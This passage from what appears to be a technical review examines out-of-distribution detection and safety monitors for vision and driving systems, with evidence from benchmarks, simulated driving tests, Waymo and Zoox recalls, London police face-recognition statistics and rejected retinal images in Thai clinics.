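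$$\text{OSA}(\theta) = \alpha \, \text{CCR}(\theta) + (1-\alpha) \, \text{URR}(\theta)$$

Operational Open-Set Accuracy (OOSA) is the open-set accuracy at a threshold chosen in advance. The chosen threshold is the one that maximises open-set accuracy on validation images and a stand-in set of unknowns, and it is then applied unchanged to other unknowns.

Fixing the threshold in advance can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Cruz and colleagues' detector, PostMax, divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector. PostMax had an AUROC of 77% on a difficult set of unknown ImageNet classes with a large transformer network, compared with 73% for maximum softmax probability. When Cruz and colleagues chose the thresholds on easier unknown classes, OOSA on the difficult set was 63% for PostMax and 67% for maximum softmax probability. The share of unknown images had also risen, from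 half in validation to five sixths in the test, so the harder unknowns may not fully explain the reversal. PostMax stayed ahead on the six other sets of unknowns.

The weight $\alpha$ matters a great deal when unknowns are rare. Cruz and colleagues usually set it to the share of known images in the test. If one image in 10,000 is unknown, rejecting every unknown adds only 0.01 percentage points to the score, while rejecting 5% of the images that an 80% accurate classifier gets right lowers it by 4 points. A threshold that rejects almost nothing would then score best, so a safety engineer would have to set $\alpha$ based on the harm each error causes.

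Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether thresholds carry over to threats that nobody anticipated. They used four detectors on two networks and three image datasets, with nine threats: three sets of new classes, three kinds of image alteration and three kinds of adversarial attack. For each threat, they chose the threshold on one of four tuning sets:

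- known images only
- known images and the threat itself
- known images and the other eight threats
- known images and all nine threats

The second option worked best, but it requires knowledge that a system facing unforeseen hazards lacks. Tuning on known images alone gave better results than tuning on the other eight threats on a measure that balances caught errors against accepted correct answers, and about the same F1 score. Dang and colleagues suggest that a mixture of threats spreads the scores so widely that the threshold suits none of them well. Their tests compare ranks over many cases, so they show which tuning set usually performs best but not how much it improves safety.

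In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) give an example of how much performance a system can lose when its thresholds are chosen using different unknowns from those in the test. Their system accepts an image only if its OOD score (ReAct) and its softmax confidence both pass their thresholds. They chose both thresholds using CIFAR-100 as known images and CIFAR-10 as unknowns, then tested with handwritten digits as unknowns. The F1 score was 26.0, compared with 31.9 for the best thresholds on the test data. At the transferred thresholds, using both scores instead of softmax alone gained only 1.6 points, less than the 5.9 points lost through the choice of thresholds.

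Weather can also make a threshold that was right at the factory wrong on the road. Suppose ordinary images have scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold flags the most unusual 5%. If fog makes every image look more unusual by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 26%, or about 9,300 an hour. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) points out that fog also changes the scores of unknown objects, and reports that detectors fitted to the training data can fall to an AUROC of around 0.5 under such shifts. Its own detector adapts to batches of incoming images and improved AUROC on shifted ImageNet tests by at least 9 points, but the method relies on known and unknown inputs arriving together under the same conditions.

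### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs

Dang and colleagues gave a detector credit for rejecting wrong predictions, whether or not the image was unfamiliar. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that any safety monitor should aim to do this, a task usually called failure detection. An ideal OOD detector would accept familiar images that the network mislabels and reject unfamiliar ones that it labels correctly. When Guérin and colleagues moderately brightened CIFAR-10 images, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. Rejecting all the brightened images would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one.

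They then simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels of known and unknown images. In most tests with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the network's wrong outputs, because it accepted every known image that the network had mislabelled. This percentage depends on the ratio of known to unknown images. If a network is 92% accurate on known images and the test has 10,000 known and 10,000 unknown images, there are 10,800 wrong outputs and the perfect detector misses 800 of them, or 7.4%. With 10,000 known images and only one unknown image, it would miss 800 out of 801.

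*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods from several fields on this basis. Its metric, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), is the error rate among the accepted images, averaged over every possible confidence cut-off. Lower values are better. If four images, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.146. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for a transformer network trained on CIFAR-100.

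| Test images | Softmax | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 | 24 | 21 |
| Unseen kinds of a known class | 70 | 86 | 158 |
| Corrupted | 69 | 79 | 83 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| House numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |

Softmax performed best on images with known labels, while the OOD scores did slightly better on new classes. Across all their datasets, Jaeger and colleagues found no published method that beat the softmax baseline over a realistic range of failures. They conclude that common OOD methods are useful mainly for far-OOD inputs.

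They also found a fault that could affect a detector on small hardware. Softmax probabilities very close to 1 round to exactly 1, so the detector can no longer rank them. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions was 95% with 64-bit numbers, 86% with the usual 32-bit numbers and 69% with 16-bit numbers.

The case for OOD detection rests partly on some errors being more dangerous than others. A car that mistakes a van for a lorry will probably brake for it anyway, but one that mistakes a ladder for a road marking may drive over it. Failure detection counts each of these as one error, so 800 harmless confusions can outweigh one dangerous mistake in the score. It also rewards a monitor for accepting a correct label even when relying on that label is dangerous, as with the overturned lorry.

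*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) adds that a change in appearance can make the task itself ill-posed, even when the classes stay the same. If an artefact hides the part of a scan that shows the disease, a network may still return the right diagnosis by luck. Failure detection would count that diagnosis as a success, though a doctor should not rely on it. For milder changes, Li and colleagues, who criticised OOD methods in 2025, point out that many users would prefer a network that copes with the change to a detector that flags it.

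A monitor that only checks the label of each detected object can't catch an object that the perception system misses. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes simulated drives with Apollo, a complete self-driving software system. In one, Apollo's perception never detected a deer, and the car hit it. To catch this kind of failure, a monitor would need to examine the whole image or use another sensor.

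Later work tries to combine the two targets. *TrustLoRA* (2025) treats unknown classes and misclassified known images as one group to reject, but finds that networks are poor at separating known from unknown classes once the known images have changed in appearance. Li, Sha and colleagues use a separate score for each target. For an ImageNet network, adding a Mahalanobis score to softmax lowered AURC from 98 to 77 with far-OOD images, and from 241 to 226 with near-OOD ones. Their metric uses the test data to select the best pair of thresholds at each level of acceptance, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. The reported gain is therefore an upper limit on the gain in a deployed system.

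Separate scores could also trigger different responses. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, suggests that a system that can't determine whether an object is a car or a truck could fall back on the label "vehicle". For an unfamiliar object, the system might instead use a backup sensor or a higher-resolution image.

### Driving, taxiing and landing with a monitor

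Researchers run the same system with and without the monitor to find out whether its alarms prevent harm. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions determine what its sensors receive next, so a late warning can end in a simulated crash. The survey cites work by Haq and colleagues in which simulation revealed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed.

It also describes a framework by Guérin and colleagues that measures a monitor's safety gain, residual hazard and availability loss. Suppose a vehicle has 20 collisions in 1,000 simulated trips without a monitor. With one, it has 5 collisions but abandons 100 trips that would have ended safely. The safety gain is the 15 collisions prevented, the residual hazard is the 5 that remain, and the availability loss is 10% of the trips. Availability loss matters because a monitor could prevent all 20 collisions by cancelling every trip.

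Stocco and colleagues replayed the same simulated drives with and without a monitor, counting avoided failures and unnecessary interventions. Cofer and colleagues simulated an aircraft taxiing under the control of a neural network. Their monitoring system kept the aircraft on the runway in every test case where the network would have steered it off, but the result covers only those cases. For drones making emergency landings, Guérin and colleagues scored the safety of each landing zone to measure how much a monitor improved the choice of zone.

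Xiong and colleagues ran a more detailed experiment with UniAD, a network that turns camera images into a planned path. Their monitor estimates whether the plan will cause a collision, not whether the images are unfamiliar. It uses UniAD's internal representation of the plan and of nearby road users, along with the predicted distances between them. They trained it on plans labelled as colliding or safe. If the estimated risk is high, the car brakes to a standstill.

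The test of the monitor used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that reconstructs real street scenes and adds a vehicle that is either stationary in the car's path or on a collision course from the front or side. UniAD crashed in 63.9% of runs on its own and in 23.7% with the monitor. Without the predicted distances, the monitor cut the rate to 26.5%. This is strong evidence that a monitor can prevent collisions in emergencies, but the test covered only emergencies, so it gives little idea of how often the car would brake unnecessarily on an ordinary drive.

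The monitor's precision depends heavily on how common colliding plans are in the test data. At the threshold that caught half the colliding plans, 95% of its alarms were correct in NeuroNCAP, compared with 63% on nuScenes, a collection of ordinary drives. Half of the NeuroNCAP samples were positive, compared with 8% of the nuScenes samples, where a plan counted as colliding if it came within a metre of another road user. With 8% positives, the detection and false-alarm rates from NeuroNCAP would give a precision of 62%, so the lower share of positives alone can explain the drop. If one plan in 10,000 were dangerous, the same rates would give a precision of about 0.2%.

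On nuScenes, the monitor also predicted collisions much better than a general measure of uncertainty. For UniAD, its AUROC was 90%, compared with 64% for the spread of plans across repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. This supports Guérin and colleagues' view that a monitor should target the failure itself. But 11% to 21% of collisions, depending on the planner, involved an object the planner had not detected. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the version of the monitor without predicted distances caught a smaller share of these collisions than of the others. Planners are likely to miss unknown objects, so a monitor that depends on the planner's outputs may work least well in the cases where OOD detection is most needed.

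Other researchers have begun to measure availability more directly. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) records collisions, the time taken and whether the simulated vehicle reaches its destination, so a car that avoids crashes by staying still scores badly. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) compares the safety gained from a perception monitor with the availability lost to unnecessary interventions. Lost availability can itself be a hazard. The researchers who ran the Apollo simulations warn that an unnecessary stop can lead to a collision, and 11 of their 1,200 runs ended in a collision, an unnecessary stop or a wrong destination.

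*EvoEye* (2026) also uses the complete Apollo software, but grades monitors on the precision and recall of their collision warnings. This test accounts for errors throughout the driving software. Researchers would still have to let the car act on a warning to show that it leaves enough time to brake.

Closed-loop tests also need many runs when collisions are rare. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares ways of deciding which parts of an image a car should examine closely. Over 465 simulated runs, the new method had 2 collisions that braking could have prevented, and the alternatives had between 5 and 8. If two methods were equally safe and the runs were independent, 10 collisions would split 2 to 8 or more unevenly about one time in nine. The paper therefore describes the experiment as a test of braking behaviour, not driving safety. A safety case for a monitor would need far more runs,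 or scenarios chosen to make collisions common, but such scenarios distort the false-alarm figures.

### A person as the fallback

UniAD's simulated car braked by itself, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the monitor alerted a driver instead. Whether a person can tolerate a given false-alarm rate depends partly on how many images the system processes. If it wrongly flags 5% of images, a radiologist with 100 scans a day has five extra scans to check, while a driver whose system processes 10 frames per second gets a false alarm every two seconds on average.

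Drivers also have much less time than radiologists. If a driver needs four seconds to look up, understand the scene and take control, a car at 100 km/h travels 111 metres before the driver acts. If the car first detected an obstacle 50 metres away, the limit of the laser-scan tests, it would have to start braking before the driver could take over. A handover makes more sense for a slower change, such as thickening fog, which the system can report well before it becomes dangerous.

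Hodge and colleagues expect frequent false alarms to cause distrust, so people may not respond as designers hope even when they have enough time. An experiment on human fallback should therefore reproduce the alarm rate people will face in use. Volunteers who receive ten alarms in an afternoon, most of them correct, will probably take each one more seriously than a driver who has already dismissed hundreds of false ones.

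## Records of deployed systems

Deployed systems encounter smoke, floods, blurred photographs and strangers in unstaged conditions, and their mistakes affect real people. Recall reports, police statistics and clinical studies record some of what happens, but they rarely identify which component failed or whether the system had a detector for unfamiliar inputs. So even when a record shows that a system handled a situation badly, it may not show whether a better detector would have prevented the incident.

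### Smoke and floodwater

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles on American roads must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Robotaxi companies own their fleets, so they can carry out a recall by updating the software or restricting where the cars drive. The robotaxi companies Zoox and Waymo left the form's space for the cause of the defect blank in their 2026 reports on smoke, flooding and construction zones, so the evidence consists of a short description of each defect, a list of dates and an outline of the remedy. Neither company mentioned an OOD score or a threshold.

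On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car came upon a fire scene in Las Vegas (The Next Web, *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*) that was hidden by heavy smoke and not yet marked with cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox filed, the car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with a remote operator's guidance, and first responders placed cones across two of the three lanes.

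Zoox wrote that its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". This suggests that the car failed to notice the smoke or noticed it too late, though the wording could also mean that it detected the smoke and responded poorly. The car braked hard, so it eventually reacted to something, perhaps the smoke or an object behind it. Zoox described its update as improving an "existing capability" to handle smoke, so its engineers had foreseen the hazard. The incident is therefore poor evidence about how the system handles objects that its developers did not anticipate.

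An earlier warning would have helped only if the car had a good fallback. Stopping is the obvious one, but a car that stops inside a fire scene can get in firefighters' way, a risk Zoox listed. The head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, told robotaxi companies that the agency had documented multiple cases of their vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, according to The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Zoox found no other event like this one in its records, but with a fleet of 105 cars, this is little evidence of how often such events would happen in a larger fleet. A single event is statistically compatible with an expected number from about 0.03 to 5.6.

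Waymo's recall over flooded roads is a much clearer case of a car that detected a hazard and responded badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car met an impassable flood on a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". A perfect flood detector would have made no difference, because the car had already detected the water.

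The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and altered maps to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. In safety-case terms, it narrowed the operational design domain while it worked on a permanent remedy.

### Cones and closed lanes

Six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in April 2026, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. This was a failure to notice ordinary road equipment. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place.

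On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A detector might have helped with the failure to recognise the zone, which is a perception problem, but a car with the wrong priorities may have identified the cones correctly and judged something else to be more dangerous, which would be a planning error and need a different repair. Waymo did not state how many of the seven cars each cause affected.

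The number of cars also matters because cars in a fleet run much the same software, so when one makes a mistake, others are likely to repeat it in the same conditions. Seven entries on one day are therefore weaker evidence of seven separate flaws than they would be if the cars had seven human drivers, but they show how quickly one flaw can endanger many vehicles.

On 16 June, Waymo began installing a remedy that addressed both causes. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down unnecessarily is less disruptive than braking hard unnecessarily, so a system that responds by slowing can tolerate a higher false-alarm rate. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and finished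 updating the 3,871 affected cars by 29 June.

The problem recurred between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes, and three more followed on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None involved a collision or an injury. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, three days before the last three incidents, in which cars drove into lanes marked off with cones.

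The date on which three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 matters for judging that update. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives it as 5 November, which would be before the update. However, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places the incident in the previous week, which fits 9 November and the accounts of the recall filing.

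Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said Waymo's vehicles had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

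Another incident behind the ban involved a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes during a traffic break to hold traffic back. The Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. A police car is a familiar object, but here its movements carried an unusual instruction. A detector that looks for unknown classes would have been right to accept the police car as a known object, just as it would accept an overturned lorry. The public accounts do not show whether the Waymo car failed to interpret the manoeuvre or interpreted it and overtook anyway.

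On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over how they handle closed freeway lanes. Wilkins quotes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" such lanes, which again combines perception with response. By the end of the month Waymo had no permanent remedy, so it was keeping the cars off freeways.

### A hidden officer and other familiar objects

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but the officer was then temporarily hidden from view. NHTSA's notice describes the defect as a car stopping for a hand signal but possibly not staying stopped, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面 in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车*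 (2026).

A car with this defect must have detected the officer, because it obeys the first signal. When something then blocks its view of the officer, the camera image may show only an ordinary junction, with nothing unusual for a detector that scores each frame separately to flag. The car needs to store the instruction, and street-scene benchmarks that score single frames do not test whether it does.

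Waymo's earlier recall over school buses also involved a familiar object. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that responded to a school bus in September 2025 by slowing to 5 mph, but then wrongly drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's software update had failed, because most of the recorded violations came after the update.

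A 2025 Zoox recall is harder to classify. At speeds below 0.5 metres per second, the car might not detect a person lying right beside it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*. Detectors may do worse on people lying down because most people in street images are upright. But the defect applied only at certain positions next to the vehicle, so another possible explanation is a blind spot in the sensors, which no analysis of the images could fix.

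Amazon, which owns Zoox, has applied for a patent on a method for making a self-driving system signal when it detects something it does not recognise, according to TechNews' *Amazon 自駕車新專利* (2026). A patent application does not show whether any car uses the method or how well it works.

None of these recalls provides a miss rate that can be compared with a benchmark's. Waymo's cars had 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days, but the rate depends on how many closed lanes they encountered. If they encountered 1,000, they failed about 1% of the time, and if they encountered 100,000, about 0.01%. Recall reports also concentrate on dangerous behaviour, so they do not include a count of the times a car stopped or slowed unnecessarily. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but this could be true even if the cars handled closed lanes badly, since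 most driving does not involve any.

### Police watchlists

Police use of face recognition produces better statistics because the software counts every face it processes and officers check its alerts. London's Metropolitan Police uses software to compare faces from street cameras with a watchlist. Its *Live Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2025) lists 3,147,436 faces, 2,077 alerts and 10 false alerts in the year to September 2025.

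The force reports that 0.0003% of all scanned faces led to a false alert. As a share of alerts, false alerts make up 0.5%, or about one in 208. Both figures are correct. The rate per face is relevant to a passer-by who is not on the list, while an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the rate per alert.

The share of alerts that are false depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past. About one scanned face in 1,500 produced a correct alert that year. If listed people had been a hundred times rarer, the software would have produced about 21 correct alerts and the same 10 false ones, so about a third of its alerts would have been wrong. The force chooses the watchlist and the location, and its low share of false alerts might not hold where few listed people pass.

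An earlier dispute arose from the same choice of denominator. The *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) examined 42 matches from six trials. Officers dismissed 16 matches as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22 people, of whom 14 were the wrong person and eight the right one. The University of Essex researchers therefore reported that only 19% of the matches were verifiably correct. The police replied that the error rate was about one in 1,000 faces. Both figures could come from the same counts because the researchers divided by matches and the police by faces. The 19% is a lower limit because nobody established the identities of the 20 people officers did not stop.

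South Wales Police had an even lower share of correct alerts at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where 2,297 of 2,470 alerts were false. The force partly blamed poor-quality watchlist photographs supplied by other organisations. The share has improved since then, but the published totals do not show how much of the improvement came from better software, stricter thresholds or better photographs.

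Police statistics also leave out people on the watchlist who pass the camera without an alert, because officers only learn about the people the system finds. Measuring how often this happens requires a field test with people whose identities the testers know. The UK's National Physical Laboratory ran one with the Metropolitan and South Wales forces, in which about 400 volunteers on a watchlist walked past police cameras among the public. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports that the system found 89% of them at a threshold of 0.6.

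At the same threshold, the system falsely matched about one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 people, and one in 60,000 when it held 1,000. The formula for list size predicts this tenfold difference when the probability of a match between two strangers is about one in 60 million. The Metropolitan Police's rate was lower, at one in 315,000, but it is not directly comparable because the force may have used another threshold, its lists differed, and its cameras may have counted the same person more than once.

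Differences between groups remain hard to measure at such low rates. Eight of the ten people in the Metropolitan Police's false alerts were Black. If the software were equally likely to misidentify anyone, a count of eight or more would occur by chance about once in 300 times if a third of the people scanned were Black, and about once in 18 if half were. Interpreting the figure therefore requires knowing the ethnic makeup of the people scanned. Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6 or above, but more false matches for Black people at lower thresholds.

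The Guardian reported in December 2025 that British police chiefs had raised the threshold for searches of the national police database, a separate system that compares photographs after an event, because its errors disproportionately affected women and Black people. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Those figures include wrong matches, so they don't show how many useful leads the forces lost.

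The false-match rates in these police records are far lower than the error rates in most OOD benchmarks. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of scanned faces, an ordinary benchmark rate, would have produced about 157,000 false alerts in London that year. The tasks differ, however, so the lower rate does not show that face recognition has solved the problem other detectors face. A watchlist alert requires a close match to one of a limited number of people, while a road-object detector has to find objects that match none of its known classes. The police also accept that they will miss some listed people, but missing an obstacle on the road is more serious.

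### Rejected images in clinics

Medical software often rejects poor-quality images instead of giving a result. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes what happened after such rejections at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes, and a Google system checked the photographs for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The designers had made the system reject poor photographs to reduce the risk of a wrong result.

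In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, which made it harder to take clear photographs. When retakes failed, the procedure was to refer the patient to an eye specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. A referral could mean a long journey and time off work. Nurses found the rejections frustrating, and one said she could read some of the blurry images the system rejected. The researchers later changed the procedure so that specialists would review the rejected photographs and the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral.

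The share of patients affected could be higher than the share of images. If each patient needs one usable photograph of each eye and the system rejects 21% of images independently, 38% of patients will have at least one image rejected. But rejections probably aren't independent, because small pupils, cataracts or a bright room can spoil both photographs, so the share of patients affected under this procedure should be between 21% and 38%.

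A later study of the system in Thailand's national screening programme followed 7,651 patients at nine clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports that 31.5% of them were referred. The referrals were for signs of disease, unusable images or poor eyesight, so this figure is not a rejection rate.

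Rejection rates can be lower when staff have more ways to get a good picture. In an American trial of another retinopathy system, IDx-DR, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) obtained usable images from 96% of participants. Operators had training and could retake photographs or use drops to widen the pupils. The difference from the Thai results reflects rooms, equipment and procedures as much as software. The two figures are also counted differently, because the trial counted people after repeated attempts, while the Thai figure counts images.

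The Thai system's 21% rejection rate includes both necessary and unnecessary rejections, so it is not directly comparable to the 5% of known images rejected at the standard benchmark setting, all of which are false alarms. To separate the two kinds, researchers would have to run the retinopathy network on the rejected photographs and compare its output with a specialist's diagnosis. They would also need to check accepted photographs for errors, because the rejection rate does not measure how many bad images were accepted.

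In MRI, staff already reject images by eye. *Toward Quantifying the Prevalence, Severity, and Cost Associated With Patient Motion During Clinical MR Examinations* (Andre et al., 2015) reviewed a week of clinical examinations at one hospital. Staff had repeated at least part of the scan in 19.8% of examinations. Severe movement occurred among 29.4% of inpatients and emergency patients, compared with 7.5% of outpatients. A detector whose rejection threshold was set on outpatients' scans could therefore reject a much larger share of images from inpatients.

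These repeats do not show how often software should reject a scan, because image flaws can affect radiologists and networks differently. In the tumour-outlining tests by Vasiliuk and colleagues, simulated motion barely affected the network. The consequences for patients also differ, since someone still in the scanner may lose only a few minutes to a repeated sequence, whereas a patient in Thailand could lose a day's work if an eye photograph is rejected.
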